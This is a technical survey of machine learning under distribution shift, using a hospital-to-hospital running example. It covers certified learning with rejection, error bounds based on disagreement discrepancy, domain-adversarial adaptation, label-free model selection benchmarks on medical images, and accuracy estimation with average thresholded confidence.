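*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives a general reason why a certifying learner can need more cases than an ordinary learner when labels may be noisy. The number of cases a certifying learner needs depends on how well rules in H can fit random labels. For ordinary learning with a known input distribution, the number depends on a different measure of H's richness, and it is never larger and sometimes far smaller.

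### What acceptance still assumes

If no rule in H is perfect at both hospitals, soundness weakens to a target error of O(lambda) + ε, where lambda is the smallest combined error of any one rule in H. The constant factor on lambda can be large. The general moment-matching theorem gives a bound of 32 · lambda + ε, so a lambda of 3% permits an error of 96% before adding ε.

Better algorithms can reduce the constant, but Klivans and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.13 that none can remove the dependence on lambda. Suppose a learner's error on T is guaranteed to be at most 0.9 · lambda + 2%, for a class H that contains the opposite of each of its rules. S and T have identical inputs, some rule in H labels S perfectly, and T's labels are either the same as S's or all reversed. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and completeness requires it to accept. Its model's errors on T in the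 two cases add up to 100%. But lambda is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the guarantee allows errors of only 2% and 92%, which add up to 94%, and it must fail in at least one case.

Klivans and colleagues call this construction contrived, and no hospital reverses every diagnosis, but T's doctors might adopt a broader definition of pneumonia that changes the label of 10% of patients. The images would stay the same, so the test would still have to accept, even though a model that was perfect at S would now be wrong about those 10%. The certificate would remain formally true, because lambda would have risen too, but nobody at T could see that without diagnoses. Refusal therefore deals with differences between the input distributions, which unlabelled images reveal, but does not check the assumption about lambda.

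Stavropoulos has brought the guarantee down to lambda + ε. Earlier versions also added the lowest source error in H. If the best rule is wrong about 5% of patients at each of two identical hospitals, lambda is 10%, so the older guarantee allows an error of 15% and the new one 10%. His learner looks for a model h such that, for every rule f in H,

disagreement between h and f at T ≤ source error of f + ε

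The learner can check this condition without target labels. When applied to the rule that achieves lambda, the condition limits how often h disagrees with that rule on T. Adding that rule's target error gives a bound of lambda + ε on the target error of h.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict a number, such as the length of a hospital stay. The guarantee, in root-mean-square error, is again the best source error plus lambda plus ε. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and suitably bounded inputs at S, the running time is polynomial. For deeper networks with more general units, the exponent in the running-time bound doubles with each layer, which rules out the networks that read X-rays. The paper also assumes a limit on how extreme T's labels can be, and proves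 that some such limit is necessary, because one patient in a million with an enormous value can make the squared error arbitrarily large without visibly changing the inputs.

### Refusing single patients

Rejecting a whole hospital is wasteful if a model is unreliable for only some of its patients. PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), lets the learner abstain on individual patients instead. (P and Q are their names for source and target.) The learner returns a model and a selector that determines which patients the model may diagnose. With high probability, the selector must reject at most a share ε of S's patients, and at most a share ε of T's patients may be both accepted by the selector and misdiagnosed by the model.

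The limit on refusals applies to S, but the engineer cares about T. Kalai and Kanade explain in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) that a low refusal rate at T is impossible in general, because T's patients may be nothing like S's. If every kind of patient is at least C times as common at S as at T, the refusal rate at T is at most ε/C. If the two hospitals have no kinds of patient in common, the selector may refuse every patient at T.

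The accuracy condition counts mistakes as a share of all T's patients, including those the selector rejects. If ε is 5% and the selector accepts only a tenth of the patients, the model can be wrong about half of those it diagnoses and still meet the condition.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, fits a model to S's labels and then searches H for a rule that agrees with the model at S but disagrees with it about many of T's patients. It excludes the patients on whom the two disagree and repeats the search until no such rule remains. When the labels contain no noise, the search gives a single disagreement among S's n cases more weight than all possible disagreements at T combined. In the straight-line example, the algorithm would exclude patients in the wedges and diagnose the rest. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on this algorithm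 to develop a practical test of whether a shift is likely to worsen a model's performance.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, if S's input distribution is unrestricted, a fast algorithm for PQ learning yields one for accepting or rejecting a whole hospital, and vice versa, even though PQ learning seems more demanding. A learner that rejects T has, in effect, distinguished the two hospitals' patients. The construction turns this into a weak test of which hospital a single patient came from, then combines many such tests to divide patients into regions. In each region, either the learner accepts or nearly all the patients come from one hospital. The selector refuses to predict in the regions where nearly all the patients come from T.

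Through the equivalence, earlier evidence also suggests that PQ learning is computationally intractable, even for half-spaces. Fast certificates therefore need assumptions about S's inputs, such as the normal distribution above, or extra information. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that half-spaces become tractable if, before seeing T's data, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

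With imperfect rules, abstention has a price. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, split lambda into its source part, lambda_S, and its target part, lambda_T. If the selector may turn away a share η of S's patients, their bound on the share of T's patients whom it accepts and the model misdiagnoses is

lambda_T + (lambda_S + lowest source error in H) / η + ε

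If all three error terms are 1%, an η of 10% gives a bound of 21% plus ε. Lowering the bound to 6% plus ε requires letting the selector turn away 40% of S's patients. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, since Goldwasser and colleagues give examples in which either the error or the refusal rate must be of the order of √lambda_S, or roughly 10% here.

### Searching for a damaging alternative

These algorithms do not cover the deep networks used on medical images. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, offer a bound that does, in exchange for an assumption about the true labels. For a trained model h and any other rule h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

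Δ(h, h′) = disagreement at T − disagreement at S

If h′ is the true labelling rule, this is exactly the amount by which the model's error rises from S to T. Nobody knows the true rule at T, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a simple rule that agrees with the model at S as much as possible and disagrees with it at T as much as possible. They assume that the true rule has no larger a discrepancy than the critic. Then

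target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, critic) + a margin for sampling error

Suppose the model's source error is 4%, and the critic disagrees with it about 3% of S's patients and 15% of T's. The bound is 16% plus the margin, which is 3.4 points for 10,000 cases from each hospital at 99% confidence. With only 68 images from T, as in the smallest target samples in their tests, the margin would be about 19 points.

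Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound. But the assumption is easier to think about, because it fails only if the true rule is worse for the model than any simple alternative. It fails on the alternating points of Ben-David and colleagues. With six points per hospital, no cut-off has a discrepancy above 1/6 from the model that calls everyone healthy, so the bound is 17%, but the model is wrong about every patient at T. The bound also assumes a single true rule for both hospitals, so it guarantees nothing if T's doctors change their definition of pneumonia.

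Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections, including medical and satellite images, where they had target labels to check it against:

| Inputs to the critic | Training method | Bound held | Average gap between bound and true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's internal features | Not domain-adversarial | 100% | 28 points |
| The network's internal features | Domain-adversarial | 100% | 19 points |
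| The network's output scores | Not domain-adversarial | 98.9% | 15 points |
| The network's output scores | Domain-adversarial | 75% | 9 points |

Domain-adversarial methods train the network to produce features that look alike in both settings. This makes it hard for any critic to behave differently at T, but may not make the model more accurate there. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this weakness from their assumption. When the bound failed for these methods, it was too low by 5 points on average.

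The bound can also fail when the search for a critic misses the largest discrepancy. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that this can happen with the training objective Rosenfeld and Garg used, even with unlimited data. Their corrected objective found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. A larger discrepancy raises the bound, which makes it more likely to hold but less informative.

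### How often a test would accept

Nobody appears to have published how often the accept-or-reject tests accept data from real hospitals. The work on these tests is almost entirely theoretical. Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the input distributions match exactly, and no two hospitals have exactly the same input distribution.

With the tolerance its proof requires, moment matching would probably reject almost every real target. The general theorem sets the tolerance for each average at ε/(100 · B² · k^(4r)), where k is the number of measurements and B limits the size of the polynomials' coefficients. For k = 2, r = 2, B = 1 and ε = 10%, the tolerance for the mean of x1 is about 4 millionths of a standard deviation. Estimating the mean that precisely takes around 65 billion patients, and half-spaces need a much higher r, which makes the tolerance even smaller. Proofs often use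 wasteful constants, and an engineer could choose a looser tolerance, but would lose the guarantee.

Even a much looser test would reject many harmless shifts. If x1 is a tenth of a standard deviation higher at T, a sample of 10,000 patients will clearly show the difference, although the two distributions of x1 differ by only 4% in total variation. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues address this with a tolerant version, which must accept whenever the total variation distance is small enough. Their patient-by-patient method also works better when T treats only part of S's population. If S's inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and T's are uniform between 0 and 1, the averages differ greatly, but a selector that rejects 5% of S's patients can reject at most 10% of T's.

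Rosenfeld and Garg's results give a rough idea of how conservative a certificate for deep networks has to be. Their bound always returns a number, so an engineer has to decide what number is too high. With the critic that never failed in their tests, the bound exceeded the true error by 28 points on average. At that gap, a model with a true error of 10% would get a bound of 38%, and a hospital that required a certified error below 20% would reject it even though its true error is low enough.

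## Experiments in adapting a model and choosing one without target labels

Most methods for adapting deep networks come with no guarantee about their error on the target, so researchers judge them by experiment. They pick a target whose labels they already have, hide those labels during training, and then use them to count the adapted model's mistakes. A method usually produces many candidate models, because its results vary with its settings and training time, so someone has to choose one. At a real hospital T, no labels are available for either the training or the choice.

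### Training features that look alike

A deep network for reading X-rays has two parts. A feature extractor g turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a classifier h turns the features into a diagnosis. The most common deep adaptation methods minimise

source error of h(g(x)) + α · distance between the features of S's and T's patients

where α sets how much the match counts. The idea comes from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, where the two quantities correspond to the source error and d/2.

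In domain-adversarial training, which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues developed in 2015 and 2016, a second classifier measures the distance. This discriminator sees only the features and tries to tell which hospital an image came from. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the features of a batch of labelled images from S and a batch of unlabelled images from T.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it tells the two hospitals apart better.
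3. Adjust h so that it diagnoses S's patients better.
4. Adjust g so that h does better and the discriminator does worse.

In practice, a single pass does all of this by flipping the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches g. If training succeeds, the discriminator does no better than chance, and the source and target features match as far as it can detect.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) lists several other families of methods. Some replace the discriminator with a formula, such as the difference between the two hospitals' feature correlations. Entropy methods train the network to make confident predictions about T's images. Pseudo-label methods have the network diagnose T's images and then train on those diagnoses as if a doctor had made them. The last two depend on the network being mostly right about T from the start. If it confidently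 misdiagnoses one kind of patient, further training reinforces the mistake.

### Perfectly matched features and a target error of 100%

Zero source error and perfectly matched features do not guarantee a low target error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), using an example in which each patient has a single score x.

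| | Hospital S | Hospital T |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | uniform from −1 to 0 | uniform from 1 to 2 |
| Who is ill | patients above −1/2 | patients below 3/2 |
| Feature g(x) | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| Distribution of the feature | uniform from 0 to 1 | uniform from 0 to 1 |
| Who is ill, by feature | patients above 1/2 | patients below 1/2 |

Before matching, calling a patient ill when x lies between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct for every patient at both hospitals. After matching, each feature value means illness at one hospital and health at the other, so any prediction based on it is right at one and wrong at the other. A classifier's error rates at S and T therefore add up to 100%, and a classifier with no errors at S misdiagnoses everyone at T.

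The bound on target error still holds. If H contains the rules that classify an interval of scores as ill, then before matching d is 2 and lambda is 0, and the bound for a perfect source model is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. After matching, d is 0 and lambda is 1, so the bound is still 1. The engineer can see that d fell but not that lambda rose, as with importance weighting in Ben-David and colleagues' Example 8.

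Different label proportions cause trouble even without such a reversal. Zhao and colleagues prove that

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (D_labels − D_features)²

whenever D_labels is at least as large as D_features. D_labels is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two hospitals' label frequencies, and D_features is the same distance between their feature distributions. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose that 10% of S's patients and 50% of T's are ill. D_labels is then 0.38, so if the features match perfectly, the two errors add up to at least 7%.

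If the match is perfect, a simpler argument gives a much higher figure. The network must then call the same share of patients ill at both hospitals. If it makes no mistakes at S, that share is 10%, so at T it misses ill patients making up at least 40% of all patients there. More generally, the error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. Zhao and colleagues show that using a separate feature extractor for each hospital does not remove their limit. Adaptation can also fail when label proportions are equal, as in the example above, where half the patients at each hospital are ill.

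They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images with different proportions of each digit. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source's training images kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have given a better network, but finding the peak required target labels.

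### Coverage and lost information

The fall in accuracy could have had causes other than label proportions. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath changed the proportions directly. They used a standard collection of handwritten digits as the source and the same collection with some of the ten digits removed as the target. Every digit in the target also appeared in the source, so a network trained on the source alone should have done well. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed more digits. If the target has no 0s, 1s or 2s, its features can match the source's only if some of its other digits take on the features of a 0, 1 or 2.

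When the target was digits printed over photographs, adaptation helped if only a few digits were missing, but with enough missing it did no better than training on the source alone. The features still contained most of the necessary information. A new classifier trained on them with target labels did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels.

Johansson and colleagues conclude that matching distributions is stricter than necessary, because coverage is enough under covariate shift. Matching can also destroy information, so covariate shift may hold for the images but not for the features. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the map sends scores of −0.25 and 1.75 to the same feature value, 0.75, although the first patient is ill and the second is healthy.

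They derive a bound on target error with a separate term for this loss of information. An engineer cannot observe the term without target labels, but it is 0 if g is invertible, meaning that one could reconstruct every image from its features. However, an invertible g cannot create overlap between two hospitals that have no kinds of patient in common.

Another of their examples has two equally good solutions as far as the data can show. Each patient has two measurements, x1 and x2, between −1 and 1, and is ill if x2 is above 0. At S the two measurements always have opposite signs, and at T they always have the same sign. Each measurement on its own has the same distribution in both hospitals, so a network that uses only one of them has perfectly matched features. It can also reach a source error of 0 either way, by calling patients ill when x2 is above 0 or when x1 is below 0. At T, the rule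 based on x2 is always right and the rule based on x1 is always wrong. (The paper prints the second rule with the wrong sign, which would make it wrong about everyone at S.)

### Scores that stand in for accuracy

An engineer with T's labels could keep the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on T, which is called oracle selection. Without those labels, the engineer has to rank the candidates with a validator, a score computed from S's labelled data and T's images. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) describes most of the common validators.

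| Validator | What earns a good score | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Few mistakes on held-out cases from S | The model may do worse on T's patients |
| Importance weighting | Few mistakes on those of S's cases that resemble T's | Covariate shift or coverage may fail |
| Entropy | Confident predictions at T | The model may be confidently wrong |
| Information maximisation | Confident predictions at T, spread evenly over the classes | T's classes may not be equally common |
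| Soft neighbourhood density | Features at T that lie close to many others | All of T's patients may end up in one cluster |
| Reverse (or circular) validation | Recovering S's labels after adapting from S to T and back | Mistakes on the way there and back may cancel out |

Suppose 90% of T's patients are ill. Information maximisation gives a perfect, fully confident model a score of 0.47 bits. A fully confident model that classifies half of the patients as ill scores 1 bit, the maximum, but its accuracy is at most 60%.

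Reverse validation would give a perfect score in Zhao and colleagues' example. The first transfer gives every patient at T the wrong diagnosis, and the transfer back reverses the diagnoses again, which restores S's labels exactly.

Deep embedded validation (DEV) is a form of importance weighting for deep networks. It uses a discriminator to estimate how closely each case from S resembles those from T, and weights the model's mistakes accordingly. The weights should average 1, and DEV uses any departure from 1 to make its estimate of target error less noisy. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, first published in 2019, reports that the models DEV selects perform nearly as well as those selected by target error. The paper also says that the organisers of VisDA, a large adaptation contest, could not release the test labels, and that the training data were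 too different from the test data to be of much use for choosing a model. The organisers therefore released labelled images from a third setting, used only for selection.

No validator can succeed in every case, for the same reason that no learner can. If the true rule in Johansson and colleagues' example were "ill when x1 is below 0", the correct ranking of the two networks would be reversed, but every validator would rank them as before. Benchmarks can help to show how often validators fail on real data.

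### The benchmarks of 2021 to 2024

For years, most published results came from models chosen with target labels. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 conference papers on UDA from 2015 to 2021, of which 35 had official code. The code for 33 of those 35 used target labels, at least in part, to choose models. Six papers reported using reverse validation, importance weighting or DEV, but the code for five of them used target labels and the code for the sixth used entropy.

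Musgrave and colleagues then ran algorithms from 20 papers on 19 transfer tasks, such as recognising objects in clip art after training on product photos. Even with oracle selection, the algorithms differed less in accuracy than published results had suggested. On one set of tasks, the largest lead over domain-adversarial training reported in 2021 papers was 20.3 percentage points, averaged over papers. In the new runs, it was 7.9 points. Many algorithms also did worse on some tasks than a network with no adaptation.

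To test validators, they collected 1.36 million data points on 11 of these tasks, each recording a validator's score and the network's source and target accuracy at one moment in training. Information maximisation, DEV and soft neighbourhood density all correlated poorly with target accuracy. On tasks with 31 kinds of object, DEV and soft neighbourhood density chose networks that were right 3.2% of the time, the same as guessing.

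Discarding every network with poor source accuracy made DEV usable, but not soft neighbourhood density. Even with this filter, the networks chosen by information maximisation and DEV scored on average about 14 and 15 points below the oracle's. These gaps are larger than the best algorithms' lead over domain-adversarial training, so the choice of validator mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

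In their 2022 benchmark, Musgrave and colleagues scored a million saved networks from ten algorithms on 31 tasks. Plain source accuracy was the best validator on average for six of the ten algorithms. But it did poorly on two of the four image collections, where the best validator was a new one that gives higher scores to networks whose predictions are both confident and varied. An engineer would have to know which kind of task T resembles before choosing between these two validators.

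In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to text, tables and brain signals, with 51 shifts in real data and several simulated ones. Most of the 20 methods they studied in detail work on fixed features, and the methods' success depended heavily on the kind of shift. For example, entropic optimal transport, which moves the source points onto the target points before training, raised accuracy from 66% to 82% in a simulated shift of the kind it was designed for, but lowered it from 85% to 60% under simulated label shift. On real data, it raised accuracy from 59% to 83% for newsgroup posts and lowered it from 70% to 62% for Amazon reviews, where the class proportions also change.

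Circular validation scores had a correlation of 0.71 with target accuracy, compared with 0.56 for importance weighting and at most 0.06 for DEV, entropy and soft neighbourhood density. The result for DEV differs greatly from what its inventors reported. Even the two best validators gave scores close to 1 to models whose accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The correlations also pool many data sets, so they partly measure how well a score separates easy data sets from hard ones, which does not help an engineer rank candidate models for a single hospital.

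Some methods lost up to 10% of accuracy when selection used a validator instead of target labels. Lalou and colleagues call this selection realistic, but for each method they used the validator with the highest average target accuracy across their real data sets, so their figures still partly depend on target labels.

### Eleven medical transfers

In August 2026, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested the whole procedure on medical images. They used nine data sets to build eleven transfers:

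- Five between collections of brain scans, to detect Alzheimer's disease.
- Four between collections of chest X-rays, to detect pneumonia. One pair of transfers runs between a large general collection, RSNA, and a collection of children's X-rays.
- Two between different types of retinal image, to detect glaucoma.

They ran ten adaptation algorithms, each at three strengths, and saved 50 networks from every training run. With repetitions, this gave over 80,000 trained networks, which they ranked with 13 validators. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a network's accuracy on ill patients and on healthy ones. A network that gives everyone the same diagnosis scores 50%.

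The algorithms' networks usually included a good one. When an oracle selected from all of them, target accuracy averaged 84.5%, compared with 87.5% for networks trained on T's labels. The oracle's choice beat the best unadapted network in all eleven transfers, and beat the network trained on target labels in four. Xiong and colleagues say they did not extensively tune the networks trained on target labels, so 87.5% is not an upper limit.

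Validators often failed to pick the model that the oracle chose. The selection gap is the difference in accuracy between the oracle's choice and the validator's. For the best validator in each transfer, the gap averaged 6.4 points and reached 10.6 in the transfer from RSNA to children. When Xiong and colleagues repeated that transfer with three other network designs, the gap was between 6.1 and 8.3 points.

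These figures overstate how well a validator would work in practice, because the best validator differed between transfers and Xiong and colleagues needed the target labels to identify it. An engineer has to choose a validator in advance. A month earlier, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) had compared validators on seven of the same transfers. The best single validator across all seven, a variant of DEV, fell 9.3 points short of the oracle on average.

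Fixing the algorithm in advance can help if it happens to suit the validator. In one transfer between brain scans, the best combination of algorithm and validator reached 89.5%, compared with 85.7% for the best validator choosing among all the algorithms and 93.2% for the oracle. But identifying that combination also required target labels.

Some validators were much worse. In two of the brain-scan transfers, the entropy validator picked networks with a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, the score for giving everyone the same diagnosis. In another transfer, the information maximisation validator picked an adapted network with an accuracy of 70.6%, but it would have picked one with 79.0% if it had chosen only from the unadapted networks.

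Xiong and colleagues traced these failures to how the validators rank networks. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when a validator puts the networks in the right order and −1 when it reverses that order.

| Validator | Networks ranked | Rank correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BNM | Retinal transfer, algorithm DALN | 0.88 |
| BNM | Same transfer, algorithm ATDOC | −0.42 |
| ClassAMI | Brain-scan transfer, algorithm MMD | 0.53 |
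| ClassAMI | Retinal transfer, same algorithm | −0.51 |
| Source error | Brain-scan transfer, one algorithm | 0.57 |
| Source error | Same transfer, leading networks from every algorithm | −0.04 |

A validator that works for one algorithm can reverse the ranking of networks trained with another. Most validators did worst when comparing networks from different algorithms, which an engineer with no preferred algorithm must do.

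Part of the gap comes from luck, which no validator could be expected to predict. Xiong and colleagues chose and scored the oracle's network on the same target images. For brain scans, they had only about 100 of these images and 1,350 candidate networks, so the highest score was probably partly due to luck. The brain-scan gaps, which average 7.3 points, are therefore likely to be too large. The other six transfers generally use far more images, and their gaps still average 5.6 points.

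### Combining networks or buying a few labels

Xiong and colleagues tried two ways to narrow the gap. In the first, which needs no target labels, each validator picks one network from each algorithm, and the final diagnosis comes from the average of the chosen networks' predictions. The second uses a small number of labels from T to choose the single network that is right most often on those images. They tested five amounts of labelled data, from 5 to 25 scans for the brain transfers and from 1% to 5% of the target validation images for the others.

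| Transfers | Combined networks | Smallest label budget | Largest label budget | Best validator | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans (5) | 87.6% | 79.0% | 84.6% | 85.2% | 92.5% |
| Chest X-rays (4) | 72.7% | 77.2% | 81.2% | 77.8% | 83.6% |
| Retinal images (2) | 64.8% | 59.7% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
| All (11) | 78.0% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 78.2% | 84.5% |

Combining networks did about as well on average as the best validator, without needing target labels to identify that validator. It beat the best validator in eight of the eleven transfers. But in one transfer between chest X-ray collections it reached only 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best validator and 82.9% for the oracle. Averaging works when the networks make different mistakes, and it can do harm when many of them are bad in the same way. An engineer could not have determined which case applied from T's images alone.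 Combining also requires the hospital to run many networks on every image.

The average for choosing with labels rose with the budget, from 74.8% to 76.5%, 78.0%, 78.7% and 79.5%. The smallest budget did worse than the best validator. This is unsurprising for brain scans, because five labelled scans allow only six possible accuracies, so many of the 1,350 candidates will tie for first place. Choosing with 25 labelled scans still did slightly worse than the best validator and 3 points worse than combining networks. Labels helped most for the chest X-rays, where the largest budget closed more than half of the gap between the best validator and the oracle.

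The results for labelled images are also slightly optimistic because Xiong and colleagues drew those images from the same set they used to score the chosen network. For brain scans, the largest labelled sample made up about a quarter of that set. They did not test whether the labels would have been more useful for training, although Musgrave and colleagues had argued in 2021 that an engineer with any target labels should train on them.

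In the July paper, Xiong and colleagues used the combined prediction to choose a single network:

1. Within each algorithm, let each validator nominate a network.
2. Average the nominated networks' predictions for each of T's images, and take the more likely diagnosis as a reference.
3. Choose the candidate that agrees most often with the reference, counting ill and healthy patients equally.

On the seven transfers, the chosen networks averaged 84.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator and 90.8% for the oracle. This reduced the selection gap from 9.3 to 6.4 points. The hospital also needs to run only one network after selection.

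However, the reference comes from the same kind of average as the combined prediction, and the seven transfers do not include the one where combining reached only 55.1%. If the reference is barely better than guessing, the candidate that agrees with it most is unlikely to be good. The method relies on the nominated networks being right about most of T's patients when they agree.

### From tested shifts to the next hospital

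Benchmarks can show how often methods fail on particular shifts, which helps engineers decide what to distrust. For example, choosing a network by entropy alone has led to networks that give every patient the same diagnosis, and few engineers would rely on it after seeing that. Comparisons with an unadapted network also help. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification*, Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues (2026) extended four existing methods to images that can have several labels at once, for use when the source data are no longer available. Half of the methods failed to improve on the unadapted network, and in two of the five transfers none of them improved on it. Büyükbaş and colleagues' own method improved on it in all five.

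A validator that does well on a benchmark can still fail on the next shift. Suppose a validator had chosen well in all eleven of Xiong and colleagues' transfers, and these were a random sample of the shifts hospitals face. A validator that fails on 24% of such shifts would still choose well in all eleven about one time in twenty.

The eleven transfers are not a random sample either. All five brain-scan transfers draw on the same research programme, and the chest X-ray and retinal transfers each run in both directions between the same collections. Every benchmark target also has labels, whereas an engineer needs a validator because T has none.

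## Experiments in predicting accuracy without target labels

Once T has chosen a model, it still needs to know how often that model will be wrong. A validator only has to rank candidate models correctly, but an accuracy estimate has to be close to the true accuracy, because T will compare it with a required minimum or with its own doctors' record. The engineer has the fixed model, held-out labelled cases from S and unlabelled images from T. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift, but they also proposed a method whose estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on most of the shifts they tried.

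### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the diagnosis it chooses. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence. But deep networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data, so this estimate is usually too high. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses confidence only to divide patients into two groups:

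1. Run the model on held-out labelled cases from S and calculate its error.
2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves the same share of S's cases below it.
3. Run the model on T's images and report the share below the threshold as its error at T.

Suppose there are ten cases from each hospital, sorted by confidence:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
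| Confidence at S | 99% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 72% | 65% | 55% |
| Correct at S? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Confidence at T | 98% | 94% | 91% | 83% | 78% | 74% | 70% | 66% | 61% | 52% |

The model makes three mistakes at S, so three of S's cases must fall below the threshold. Any value between 72% and 80% works, such as 75%. Five of T's cases fall below 75%, so ATC predicts an error of 50%.

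The threshold does not separate right answers from wrong ones even at S. Case 5 is wrong but lies above it, and case 8 is right but lies below it. These two exceptions cancel out. In any data set,

true error − estimated error = share wrong but above the threshold − share right but below it

ATC is therefore correct at T exactly when those two shares are equal there. The choice of threshold makes them equal at S, but without labels from T, we can only assume that they stay equal at T.

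Other methods predict different accuracies for the same ten patients. One uses the average confidence at T as its prediction, which gives 76.7%. Another, difference of confidences, takes the model's 70% accuracy at S and subtracts the drop in average confidence from 83.2% at S to 76.7% at T, which gives 63.5%. ATC predicts 50%. T's images don't show which of the three predictions is closest to the model's true accuracy at T.

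### Results by type of shift

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers for which they had target labels. They first rescaled each model's confidence using source data. They measured confidence by the entropy of all the class probabilities, which gives the same estimates as the highest probability when there are only two classes. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

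| Shift | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos to newly collected photos and sketches | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet photos to artificially corrupted copies | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photos to artificially corrupted copies | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Satellite images to later years and single regions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Amazon reviews to reviews by other people | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Online comments to comments that mention particular groups | 7.1 | 11.0 |
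| BREEDS, familiar subtypes (four data sets) | 4.2 to 10.3 | 10.5 to 16.1 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes (four data sets) | 6.6 to 18.3 | 21.6 to 29.9 |

These were the best results available in 2022. Garg and colleagues reported that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. For most ImageNet, CIFAR and satellite shifts, the average error was at most about 5 percentage points.

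The BREEDS collections, a harder test, group ImageNet's categories into broad classes. The network learns each class from some of its subtypes and then has to recognise others. A medical equivalent would be a pneumonia model trained on bacterial cases and used on viral ones. ATC was still the best method, but in the collection where it did worst, its estimates were off by 18 points on average. In that collection it was off by 10 points even with familiar subtypes, so new subtypes were not the only difficulty.

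Labels from one kind of shift only partly corrected accuracy estimates under another. Garg and colleagues used labelled targets with familiar subtypes to correct the difference-of-confidences method, then applied it to targets with new subtypes. In one collection, the correction reduced the method's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without using any of those labels.

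### A model in which the estimate is exact

To explain ATC's success, Garg and colleagues analysed a small artificial problem with one feature that determines the label and another that is only correlated with it. In a hospital version, the first feature is an opacity score, spread evenly from 1 to 5 for ill patients and from −1 to −5 for healthy ones. The second is the scanner type, coded +1 for portable and −1 for fixed. At S, staff mostly use portable scanners for ill patients, so the scanner type matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients.

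Suppose the model adds the opacity score to twice the scanner value and predicts illness if the sum is positive. Its confidence grows with the absolute value of the sum. It is right about every patient whose scanner matches the diagnosis. For an ill patient on a fixed scanner, the sum is the opacity score minus 2, so the model is wrong when the score lies between 1 and 2. Similarly, it is wrong about a healthy patient on a portable scanner when the score lies between −2 and −1. It therefore misdiagnoses a quarter of the patients whose scanner is misleading, and its error at S is 2.5%.

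ATC sets its threshold at a sum of size 0.5. The patients below it are those with a misleading scanner and an opacity score of size 1.5 to 2.5, and the model is wrong about half of them. If the scanner is misleading for 60% of T's patients, the true error rises to 15%, and ATC's estimate is also 15%. The estimate is exact because only the proportions of patients with and without a misleading scanner have changed, and the patients within each group look the same as before. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's estimate is exact in this setting for any linear model that gives the reliable feature a positive weight.

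Now suppose that T's patients are also less clear-cut, with opacity scores of size 1 to 2.2 instead of 1 to 5. The model misdiagnoses 83% of those with a misleading scanner, but only 58% of them fall below the threshold. Its true error is 50% and ATC reports 35%. Most of the patients it used to get right with low confidence have disappeared, while all its confident mistakes remain. (Garg and colleagues state that narrowing the range makes ATC overestimate accuracy. In this example that happens only if the range ends below 2.5. With scores of size 1 to 3, the true and estimated errors are both 30%.)

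Covariate shift holds in this example and S covers T, so importance weighting would give the correct 50% with enough data. ATC still fails because it relies on an assumption about how one model's confidence relates to its mistakes.

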